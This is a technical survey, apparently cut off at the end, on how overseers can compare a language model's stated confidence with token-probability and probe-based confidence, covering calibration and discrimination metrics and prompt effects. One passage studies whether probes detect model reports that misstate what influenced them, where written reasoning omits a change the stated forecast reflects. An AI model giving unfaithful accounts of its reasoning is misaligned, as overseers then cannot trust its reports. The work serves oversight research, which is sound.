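# Which confidence signal overseers should trust when a language model's stated and internal confidence diverge

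## Three ways to read a model's confidence, and how each is scored

A language model's confidence in an answer is an estimate of how likely that answer is to be correct, and there are three main ways to read it. Stated confidence is the estimate the model reports in words or numbers. Anyone who can see the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer can compute its token confidence. A researcher with access to the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text, can use them to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether the answer is right. The probe's output is the probe confidence. Token confidence and probe confidence together make up the model's internal confidence.

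These readings often disagree. Suppose a model answers a question about a drug dose and says it is 95% sure, while a probe on its activations gives 40%. An overseer, the person or system that decides whether to accept, check or block an answer, must decide which figure to act on. The overseer would send the answer straight to the ward at 95% but have a pharmacist check it first at 40%. Averaging the two figures equally still assumes that both signals deserve equal trust. How much trust each deserves depends on the method that produced it and on how reliable similar figures have been. Most of the direct evidence on this comes from models with downloadable weights and questions with checkable answers, so even this simple medical case goes slightly beyond it.

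### Stated confidence

To get a stated confidence, the overseer asks for it in the prompt and extracts the number from the reply. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of asking in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They requested an answer and its probability together (one-stage), or the answer first and the probability in a second turn (two-stage). They also had models list up to four guesses with a probability for each, and kept the most probable. In another variant, the models chose from phrases running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and the researchers converted each phrase into a probability using either a survey of 123 people or the measured accuracy of the answers that carried the phrase. When the overseer uses measured accuracy, "likely" becomes the share of "likely" answers that were correct, so the number reflects the model's track record rather than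 the confidence it stated.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked for the model's confidence in a separate pass. They showed it the question, the options and its earlier answer, and had it choose one of ten classes, each covering a tenth of the confidence range. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, used a number from 0 to 100, a set of five labels, and a format with no confidence scale, in which the model could answer or pass. A right answer scored one point, a wrong one minus two, and a pass zero. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than passing only when the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so the choice shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below that threshold.

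The scale on which a model states its confidence also matters. Dai and Wang (2026) found in *Beyond 0–100* that models use very little of the usual 0–100 range. Across six models, the three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's reports. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 on 42% of questions and was right on 85% of those, so the 95% in the drug-dose case may be little more than a habitual figure. A 0–20 scale did slightly better for every model tested. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, adjusted for task difficulty.

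Some replies contain no usable confidence number. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) excluded these replies, which made up about a tenth of the total in its worst setting, where long answers hit the length limit before the model gave a probability. Researchers can exclude such replies, but an overseer needs a rule for handling them.

### Token confidence

At each step of writing, a model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

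$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A model's internal confidence is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions. Kumaran and colleagues gave models four numbered options, read the probabilities of the tokens 1 to 4 right after the word "Answer:", and used the chosen option's probability as the confidence.

A free-text answer runs over several tokens, and multiplying their probabilities penalizes length: ten tokens at 0.9 each give a product of 0.35. Kim and Kang therefore use the length-normalized likelihood, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For an answer of $L$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_L$ it is

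$$c_{\text{token}}=\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i\mid \text{context},\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

and the ten-token answer now scores 0.9. The average has a cost of its own. If nine tokens of an answer have probability 0.99 and the tenth, the one that carries the date or the dose, has 0.2, the score is still 0.84. Nor does the formula measure correctness directly. It measures how predictable this exact wording was, and a model that splits its probability between "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" looks less sure than it would if only one form existed.

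The score depends heavily on the context in the formula. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and measured its score after different prompts. The mean score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer and asked for a confidence. An overseer therefore can't apply a threshold set under one prompt to another.

Tian and colleagues used a hybrid method, adapted from an earlier one. They showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and estimated the probability that it would reply "True". This still measures token confidence, but in the model's verdict on the answer rather than in the words of the answer.

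Raw token probabilities are often too high or too low across the board, and temperature scaling is the standard repair. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, divide all logits by a single number $T$ before the softmax:

$$c=\max_k\ \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. For example, logits of 2, 0, 0 and 0 give the leading option a probability of 0.71 at $T=1$ and 0.48 at $T=2$. The model's choice stays the same because the largest logit remains the largest. Guo and colleagues chose $T$ by minimizing the average negative log probability of the right answer on held-out examples with known answers. Kumaran and colleagues chose it by minimizing calibration error directly on 1,000 separate questions, and they treat the ranking of answers by confidence as unchanged. This is strictly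 true with two options, but with four, two questions can swap places in the ranking if their probability is spread differently over the losing options.

### Probe confidence

To train a probe, a researcher first runs the model on questions with known answers, without changing its weights, and saves the activations. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, so the researcher chooses which layer to read, at which point in the text, and how to combine the numbers across tokens. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, averages over tokens. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied an eight-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events, and tried all 36 layers, seven stopping points along the written reasoning and three ways of combining tokens.

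The next step is to label each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Sarfati and colleagues had another language model decide whether a free-text answer matched the reference, since string matching fails on variants like "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation". If the labels are bad, the probe learns to predict something other than correctness. In one of Kirin's tests on school mathematics, only 60.6% of answers counted as right under a limit of 224 tokens. When Kirin doubled the limit, 94.2% of the answers that reached a readable conclusion were right. Many of the answers first marked wrong had been cut off by the limit, so a probe fitted to those labels would have learned to predict answer length.

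The fit itself is usually a logistic regression. With $h$ for the list of activations, $w$ for the weights that the probe learns and $b$ for a constant,

$$c_{\text{probe}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimize the average cross-entropy loss, $-[\,y\log c+(1-y)\log(1-c)\,]$, where $y$ is the label. The loss is 3.0 for a wrong answer that the probe scored at 0.95 and 0.9 for one it scored at 0.6. Minimizing the loss moves the output towards the actual frequency of right answers. Kirin has 24,576 activation values per answer and far fewer answers than that, so the recipe first puts the values on a common scale, then reduces them to fewer components, and penalizes large weights.

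Most mistakes happen in the last step, testing on held-out questions. The data has to be split by question, not by answer. Otherwise, one sampled answer to a question can end up in the training set and another in the test set, and the probe scores well by recognizing the question. Kirin reports that an error of this kind inflated earlier results on the same model. The layer also has to be chosen on separate questions. Sarfati and colleagues chose the layer and pooling method for their forecasting model using the same test questions as their headline results, which probably inflates the probe's score somewhat. For two other models, they made these choices on separate validation questions. As a control, they trained probes on shuffled labels, and these scored near chance, as they should.

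A probe can pass all these tests by detecting something trivial, such as a conclusion already stated in the text or the difficulty of the question. In Kirin's logic puzzles, 56% of the readable answers stated the correct conclusion before the line where the probe was supposed to stop reading, so Kirin restricted a later test to the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet committed. A probe that has only learned which questions are hard will also predict errors well, even if it detects nothing about the particular answer. On 1,164 further puzzles, token confidence plus simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the activations did. But when Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, on 73 held-out pairs, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, which difficulty cannot explain. Ghosh and colleagues tested a classifier that used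 only the words of the question. In 9 of 11 settings with factual questions, it did at least as well as their probe at the layer where the probe first became informative. Their probes predict whether a model's repeated answers will agree, not whether an answer is right, so they do not measure probe confidence as defined here, but a correctness probe should face the same test.

The 40% in the drug-dose case therefore means that about 40% of the answers in the training data with similar activations were right. It applies to the new answer only to the extent that the new question resembles those in the training data.

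### Sampling agreement as a check from outside

An overseer can also measure confidence by asking the same question repeatedly, without using what the model reports or its internal computations. The overseer samples perhaps ten answers with some randomness and groups those that mean the same. Sampling agreement is the share of answers in the largest group. Semantic entropy uses all the groups and is defined as $-\sum_g p_g\ln p_g$, where $p_g$ is the share of group $g$. Ten answers that split seven, two and one give an agreement of 0.7 and an entropy of 0.80. Ten identical answers give an agreement of 1 and an entropy of 0.

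Agreement between sampled answers depends on how much randomness the overseer allows. When Sarfati and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of their forecasting model from 0.2 to 2.0, agreement fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37% over most of that range. Agreement also fails to detect repeated errors, since a model that makes the same mistake ten times out of ten gets a perfect score.

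| Signal | What the overseer needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's text | A few tokens, or a second request |
| Token confidence | Token probabilities, from the provider's interface or from the weights | Close to none |
| Probe confidence | Activations, so in practice the weights or the developer's help, and labelled answers for training | Close to none once the probe exists |
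| Sampling agreement | The model's text, many times over | Around ten more answers |

Access to token probabilities varies by provider. Kumaran and colleagues obtained them for GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface. Tian and colleagues studied several closed models that did not provide them, so the researchers estimated an answer's probability from its frequency among ten samples. Their "model probability" is therefore a form of sampling agreement. Scoring a fixed answer under a new prompt, as Kim and Kang did, requires an interface that also returns probabilities for text the overseer supplies.

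### Scoring a signal against outcomes

For $N$ answers, let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A signal is perfectly calibrated if, among all answers with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates how far a signal falls short. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each bin:

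$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\big|$$

When Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting model stated a confidence of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, so the gap used in the sum for that group is 0.23.

Discrimination is how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random; the AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. If there are $n_1$ right answers and $n_0$ wrong ones,

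$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\Big(\mathbf 1[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[c_i=c_j]\Big)$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, responds to both properties:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_i (c_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. The score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster worsens its expected score by reporting anything other than its best estimate.

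An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. A model gives 100 answers, and 60 are right. Signal A is 60% for every answer. Signal B is 95% for 70 answers, of which 55 are right, and 50% for the other 30, of which 5 are right.

A has an ECE of zero. It gives every answer the same 60% confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its Brier score is $0.6\times0.4^2+0.4\times0.6^2=0.24$. B is overconfident in both groups. Its confidence is 95% where its accuracy is 79%, and 50% where its accuracy is 17%, so its ECE is $0.7\times0.164+0.3\times0.333=0.215$. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives $60\times40=2{,}400$ pairs. B gives the right answer higher confidence in 1,375 of them and equal confidence in 950. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is $(1{,}375+475)/2{,}400=0.77$. Its Brier score is 0.212.

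A has a much better ECE than B. But if the overseer has time to check only 30 answers, A gives no basis for choosing which ones, so the checks will find about 12 of the 40 errors. With B, the overseer checks the 30 low-confidence answers and finds 25 errors. B is much more useful even though it is worse calibrated. Tian and colleagues make the same point in a footnote. They note that someone who predicts coin flips with 50% confidence every time has a perfect ECE, and that low ECE hides poor discrimination in real models too.

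The Brier score can be split into parts that show where each signal gains and loses. Write $\pi(c)$ for the share of right answers among those with confidence $c$, and $\bar y$ for the overall accuracy. Then, as Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out following work by the meteorologist Allan Murphy,

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(c-\pi(c))^2\big]}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(\pi(c)-\bar y)^2\big]}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

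Reliability is calibration error, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how well the signal sorts answers into groups of different accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, so no signal can change it. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) gives a compact derivation in two steps. First, the squared error is split into the reliability term and the variance of outcomes among answers with the same confidence. Then, by the law of total variance, the second term equals the total variance of outcomes (uncertainty) minus the variance in accuracy between confidence levels (resolution).

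| | Signal A | Signal B | Signal B after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 60% on all 100 | 95% on 70, 50% on 30 | 79% on 70, 17% on 30 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.215 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.052 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.212 | 0.160 |

The last column shows why discrimination deserves more weight than calibration when the overseer has labelled answers. Replacing 95% with 79% and 50% with 17% removes all of B's calibration error and preserves its ranking. Relabelling cannot help A, because A has only one value. Temperature scaling, however, cannot fix B, because a two-way score of 50% has a logit of zero and stays at 50% whatever $T$ is. Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another, fixes B with values of about 0.99 and −1.61.

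Resolution ignores whether higher confidence goes with right or wrong answers. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes, a classifier that gives 0 to every right answer and 1 to every wrong one has the maximum resolution, and only its very poor reliability and its AUROC of zero reveal the problem. The total Brier score can mislead in the opposite way, by making a forecaster with perfect ranking look poor. Siegert constructs a forecaster for events whose true chances are 5%, 15% and so on up to 55%. It reports every chance correctly except the highest, which it gives as 100%. Its ranking is perfect, yet its reliability term (0.034) exceeds its resolution (0.029), so always forecasting the average of 30% would earn a better Brier score. This should matter to an overseer who must take each number at face value, but much less to one who can recalibrate.

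### Three jobs for a confidence signal

All these scores compare confidence with correctness, which is the right comparison for catching errors. Overseers also want confidence signals for two other jobs, and a signal that works well for one job can work poorly for another.

One way to read a model's confidence is as a prediction of what the model will do, such as whether it will answer or decline, go ahead or ask for help. This reading is scored against the model's behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues gave four models 1,000 four-option questions and recorded both token confidence and stated confidence. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. In all four models, stated confidence helped to predict which questions the model would abstain on, beyond what token confidence predicted, even though it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026)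 describes a two-stage task of Kumaran's with a similar outcome, in which stated confidence predicted the later decision to answer or abstain better than it predicted correctness, while calibrated token probabilities tracked correctness. So the 95% in the drug-dose case may be a good guide to whether the model will stand by its answer, even if it is a poor guide to whether the dose is right.

The other job is detecting a false report, where the model's words misstate what its computation supports. Checking whether answers are correct doesn't test this, because a model can sincerely attach 95% to a wrong answer or misreport its confidence in a right one. A fair test needs cases where the experimenter knows what influenced the model. Sarfati and colleagues built some by removing one news article at a time from the forecasting model's prompt. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more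 than five percentage points, and in 107 of these the written reasoning showed no change beyond ordinary sampling noise. The probe's reading still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of the 107. They call the probe a lie detector, which overstates the result. The stated probability did reflect the article's removal, although the written reasoning didn't, and nothing in the experiment suggests an intention to deceive.

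For the same reason, a gap between 95% and 40% does not establish that the model misreported anything. The probe was trained on labels from an outside grader, and it may pick up signs of error that do not affect the model's stated number. Kirin states explicitly that the looped-model experiments do not show the model itself using what the probe reads. The gap gives an overseer good reason to check the dose but much less reason to accuse the model of dishonesty.

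## Measuring how far stated and internal confidence diverge

An overseer who has both stated and internal confidence figures for the same answers can start by measuring the gap between them. The gap varies widely with the model, the task and the prompt, so published averages can't replace this measurement. The overseer needs more than one number to describe the gap, because the two signals can differ in several ways.

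### Three measures of the gap

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, separate association, agreement in size, and calibration. Association is the degree to which the two signals rise and fall together from one answer to the next. Pearson's correlation measures it on a scale from −1 to 1. With $s_i$ for the stated confidence in answer $i$, $t_i$ for its token confidence, and bars for averages,

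$$r=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(t_i-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

Agreement in size is how close stated and internal confidence are when both are on the same scale. An overseer can average the differences between them, and keeping the sign of each difference shows which signal is higher on average. Calibration compares each signal with outcomes rather than with the other signal.

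An invented example with four answers from each of two models shows how far association and agreement in size can come apart.

| | Token confidence | Stated confidence | Correlation | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30, 50, 70, 90% | 80, 85, 90, 95% | 1 | 27.5 points |
| Model Y | 94, 96, 94, 96% | 94, 94, 96, 96% | 0 | 1 point |

Model X's two signals rank the answers identically but differ widely in value, while Model Y's are nearly equal, but knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The overseer can't tell from either row whether the answers are right. If half of Y's answers are wrong, both of its signals are about 45 points too high, and their close agreement would wrongly reassure the overseer.

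### What thirty open-weight models showed

Zhang and colleagues took these measurements on 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others were instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow instructions. The eight classification tasks ranged from judging whether a sentence is grammatical to answering general-knowledge questions, with at most 200 questions per task. Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10. For token confidence, the researchers applied the softmax to the answer options alone and took the probability of the option the model chose.

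On single questions, the correlation between stated and internal confidence averaged 0.135. At that level, one signal accounts for less than 2% of the variance in the other. The correlation rose to 0.48 when the researchers first averaged each signal within every combination of model, task and prompt.

Most of that 0.48 correlation seems to come from pooling base and instruction-tuned models. Instruction-tuned models score higher on both signals, so pooling produces a correlation even if the signals are uncorrelated within each group. The correlation of averages was 0.26 among base models and −0.005 among instruction-tuned models. The pooled figure is almost irrelevant to an overseer, who usually runs one instruction-tuned model and decides about one answer at a time.

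A difference in stated confidence between models can look like information about which answers are correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging the age of an answer's author. The models' average stated confidence ranged from 62 to 88, and the number was a far better guide to which model had produced it than to whether the answer was right. Only Claude Fable 5 had a significant positive correlation between confidence and correctness (0.12), and three models were significantly more confident when they were wrong. These results come from a single, unusual task.

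The comparison of base and instruction-tuned models also shows why an overseer should report all three measures:

| Average in Zhang and colleagues' classification tasks | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation on single questions | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between the signals (0–1 scale) | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

Instruction tuning looks harmless or even slightly helpful when measured by correlation, although the difference just misses the usual threshold for significance. However, the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence is about 50% higher in the instruction-tuned models. The study compares finished models, so it can't identify which part of the training raises stated confidence.

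High association between stated and token confidence can mean little. When models had to pick the humorous misspelling of a film title or a band's name, they did poorly, yet the two signals agreed unusually well. Zhang and colleagues suspect that both signals followed how familiar the strings looked. They also report that association tends to be higher on easier tasks, but the evidence is thin. Across all eight tasks, the 95% interval for the trend runs from −0.84 to 1.56, and it excludes zero only after they drop the misspelling task.

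The evidence that difficulty affects the gap is stronger. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) gave five instruction-tuned models of three to eight billion parameters a hard test with ten options per question. The models got 16% to 29% right. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token confidence on the same questions. On four easier benchmarks, stated confidence was typically about as well calibrated as token confidence, or better. An overseer who measures a small gap on easy questions has therefore learned little about the gap on hard ones.

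Free-text answers need a different comparison because any token may carry the important part of the answer. On two such tasks, Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers per question and compared the average stated confidence with semantic entropy. They treat semantic entropy as an internal signal, though it measures agreement among the sampled answers. For the instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, the correlation between stated confidence and agreement ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on trivia questions, but only from −0.02 to 0.25 on questions about a passage. In machine translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found little or no correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities in two models.

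### Why bunched scores destroy the correlation

A low correlation can mean that two signals conflict, or merely that one of them hardly varies. Suppose stated confidence equals token confidence plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of token confidence, the correlation between them is

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+0.1^2}}$$

This gives 0.89 when token confidence is spread widely ($\sigma=0.2$) and 0.20 when it is close to 100% for nearly every answer ($\sigma=0.02$). The link between the signals is the same in both cases, but noise obscures it when token confidence varies little.

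Zhang and colleagues found that both stated confidence and token confidence can bunch within a narrow range. Their smaller base models mostly stated 8 or 10, whatever the token probabilities were. Larger base models used more of the scale, and the correlation between the two measures was higher. In large instruction-tuned models, token confidence often bunched close to 1, and the correlation stayed flat or fell as models grew. The average correlation dropped from 0.34 in Qwen2.5 to 0.22 in Qwen3. The standard deviation of the stated scores on the ten-point scale also fell, from 1.23 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to 0.71 in its Qwen3 counterpart.

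They conclude that stated confidence loses information. If a model reports many different internal states as the same "9", nobody can recover the differences from that number. Spreading the scores out is not a general fix. Across 363 combinations of model, task and prompt, a spread one standard deviation wider was associated with better ranking (a correlation 0.19 standard deviations higher), but also with a distance between the signals 0.78 standard deviations larger. These associations don't show that forcing a model to vary its numbers would improve anything.

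Even a weak ranking signal may have some use. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting the votes by stated confidence raised this to 75.3% with three verbal levels and 78.3% with a 0–10 score. The majority vote used a prompt that did not ask for confidence, so the different prompt may account for part of the gain.

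### What cues and example scores do

Changing the prompt can change a model's stated confidence even when the question stays the same. Zhang and colleagues added short remarks before the task when prompting three models of seven to eight billion parameters. Some remarks praised the model ("You are a genius"), some criticized its last answer, and some were irrelevant, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. In another variant, they told the model to make its stated confidence reflect its softmax probabilities.

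| Addition to the prompt | Mean stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to match the probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Praise, criticism and talk of toasters all raised stated confidence and weakened its link with token confidence. Criticism and talk of toasters raised stated confidence by about the same amount, which suggests that almost any added text has an effect and that praise has a somewhat larger one. The researchers instead attribute the changes to tone. The instruction to match the probabilities made no significant difference to either column.

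Example scores in the prompt also affect the scores a model gives. The researchers showed base models two worked examples, each with a confidence score, and tried every pairing of scores. Close but different scores, such as 5 and 6, gave the best results. When both examples had the same score, the models' own scores varied less, and a very high example pushed them towards 8 to 10. An overseer who copies a prompt with "Confidence: 95" in its example may cause the bunching that later makes the signal look useless.

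### Token confidence is not the truth either

An overseer can't tell from a wide gap between stated and internal confidence which signal is wrong, and in an instruction-tuned model both may be. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the internal figure as the model's real belief and the stated figure as a distorted report of it, because token probabilities are themselves often miscalibrated. In the instruction-tuned models they tested, token confidence had an ECE of about 0.29, as bad as stated confidence. In base models it was between 0.13 and 0.14, clearly better than stated confidence.

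Token confidence also depends on how researchers calculate it, which they often don't state. For a multiple-choice question, they can take the raw probability of the chosen letter or divide it by the total probability of all valid letters. If the model is very likely to begin its answer with a word such as "Let", every letter has a low raw probability, even when one is much more probable than the others. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that switching between the two definitions changed ECE by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, ECE was 0.891 with the raw probability and 0.066 with the normalized one.

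### How the same answers can favour either signal

For free-text answers, the prompt researchers use to compute token confidence matters at least as much. Kim and Kang showed how much this prompt can change the score of a fixed answer, and also tested whether it changes which signal looks better. They compared token confidence with stated confidence on the same answers in 20 settings, running five instruction-tuned models on four question sets each.

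Kim and Kang found that the prompt used to score token confidence can change whether it ranks answers better than stated confidence does. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. For the same answers, token confidence averaged 0.568 when they scored the answers after a bare question, and 0.757 when they scored them after the prompt that had produced them. The better signal changed in 8 of the 20 settings even when they required the 95% intervals to support the result under each prompt. The shift also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

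Which prompt gives token confidence a lower ECE depends on the model's accuracy. Token confidence was mostly too low after the bare question and always too high after the original prompt. The original prompt's scores were closer to the model's accuracy in 8 of the 10 settings where it answered more than half the questions correctly, and in none of the settings where it answered fewer than half correctly.

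Adding an instruction to give only a short guess raised the AUROC of token confidence from 0.549 to 0.722, while moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the reply had little effect. This is probably because a model given only the question tends to reply in a full sentence, so it assigns a low probability to a two-word answer whether or not the answer is right. In a multiple-choice format, where the model replied with a letter, which of the two signals ranked answers better never changed.

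Other choices mattered less, or only in some conditions. Requiring answers to match the reference answer exactly, rather than just contain it, changed the difference in ECE between the signals by 0.181 after the bare question but by only 0.005 after the original prompt. Using a different formula for calibration error changed the difference by at most 0.027 on average.

Stated confidence also had a weakness, because on trivia questions it depended more on the form of an answer than on whether the answer was correct. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for the models to rate, the models gave the standard form of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form, but only 0.074 more than a plausible wrong answer.

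These results may explain some of the disagreement in the literature. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve published comparisons that used fifteen methods in total. Six methods measured the internal signal under a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, five used a prompt that did, and four had prompts that weren't fully specified. No prompt is neutral, so overseers have to choose one based on how they will use the signal. An overseer who screens a model's own answers should compute token confidence under the prompt that produced them. The overseer also has to recalibrate under that prompt, because a correction fitted under one prompt and applied under another worsened the Brier score by 0.05 to 0.15 on average.

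### Getting more detail out of the stated number

Bunching also distorts the scoring of stated confidence against outcomes. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, tested Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four text-classification tasks. On one set of film reviews, Qwen used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its reports were exactly 95%. An overseer who rejected the least confident 23.6% of those answers would have 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next available threshold would reject 39.7%.

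Researchers often score confidence-based screening by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as the overseer rejects more of the least confident ones. When a confidence signal takes few distinct values, the curve has few real points, and the score depends on whether the researcher joins them with straight lines or with steps that hold accuracy level until the next real threshold. For Qwen, agreement among four sampled answers was the best of five methods with straight lines, at 0.808, but the worst with steps, at 0.683. Token confidence scored 0.723 either way.

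Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend joining the points on the curve with steps instead of straight lines. They are right about the upper end, where accuracy is set by convention to 100% once the overseer has rejected every answer. A straight line to that point shows accuracy rising as the overseer rejects more of a large group of tied answers, but rejecting some of them at random would not make the rest more accurate. Between lower thresholds, steps somewhat understate the accuracy an overseer could get, because rejecting part of a tied group at random would come close to the straight line.

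Their remedy for bunching uses the probabilities behind the written digits. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits. The method replaces the written number with an expected value,

$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\cdot P(\text{tens}=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\cdot P(\text{units}=d)$$

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7, 8 with 0.2 and 7 with 0.1, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with 0.2. The tens contribute 86 and the units 4, so the weighted average is 90, compared with the 95 the model wrote. The formula treats the digits as independent as an approximation, because the interface gives units probabilities only for the tens digit the model wrote.

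For Qwen, the method turned at most 12 distinct confidence values per task into at least 630, which gives the overseer finer thresholds. On the film reviews, the overseer could now reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of answers. The area under the curve rose from 0.713 to 0.736, about the same as averaging the stated confidence of four samples, with a quarter of the compute. But the ranking barely improved, with AUROC rising from 0.661 to 0.670, and the model remained overconfident, with ECE still at 0.23.

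The formula also needs token probabilities, so it can't be used where the provider withholds them. It covers only two-digit numbers, so the overseer needs another rule for 100. Dai and Wang found that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 on 68% of questions. The result mixes stated and token confidence, so anyone measuring the gap between the two should also keep the original stated number.

### A measuring procedure

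Most of this evidence concerns token confidence in open-weight models on questions with known answers. The same steps work for a probe if none of the test questions were in its training data.

1. **Fix the answers.** Collect the model's answers to questions like those it will face in use, and save the exact wording. Take both signals and the correctness label from those same answers, and compute token confidence under the prompt that produced them. Two hundred questions are enough for a rough picture. When Zhang and colleagues drew repeated samples of that size, about 94% of their estimates fell within 0.10 of the value from a larger pool. That is still too coarse to tell a correlation of 0.10 from one of 0.15.

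2. **Vary the prompt format.** Change the scale, the wording of the request and any example scores. Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence from three formats barely correlated, and *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that methods with good calibration or discrimination are often not robust to changes of prompt. Count the replies without a readable number separately for each format. Under one paraphrase, Karmakar and Chatterjee could read a confidence in only 0.2% of one model's replies on a benchmark.

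3. **Report all three measures.** Give the correlation together with the spread of each signal, so that a reader can tell conflict from bunching. Give the average difference with its sign. Score each signal against outcomes with both ECE and AUROC.

4. **Look at single items as well as averages.** Compute the correlation within one model and one task before pooling anything. Then pull out the answers on which the signals disagree most, such as those with a stated confidence above 90% and an internal confidence below 50%, and count how many are right. For the drug dose with 95% stated and 40% from the probe, the accuracy of past answers with a similar pair of readings is a better guide than either number alone.

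## Which signal better separates right answers from wrong ones

To find out which signal better tracks the truth, an overseer has to check both against answers known to be right or wrong. Published comparisons disagree about which is better. Early evidence for stated confidence came in 2023, when Tian and colleagues found it better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Kim and Kang list later comparisons that favoured either token confidence on less common questions or agreement among sampled answers. Part of the confusion comes from treating calibration and discrimination as the same thing. Probes are usually better calibrated than the raw stated number, partly because researchers fit them to labelled answers. Their advantage in discrimination is less consistent, and they had none in one well-documented case.

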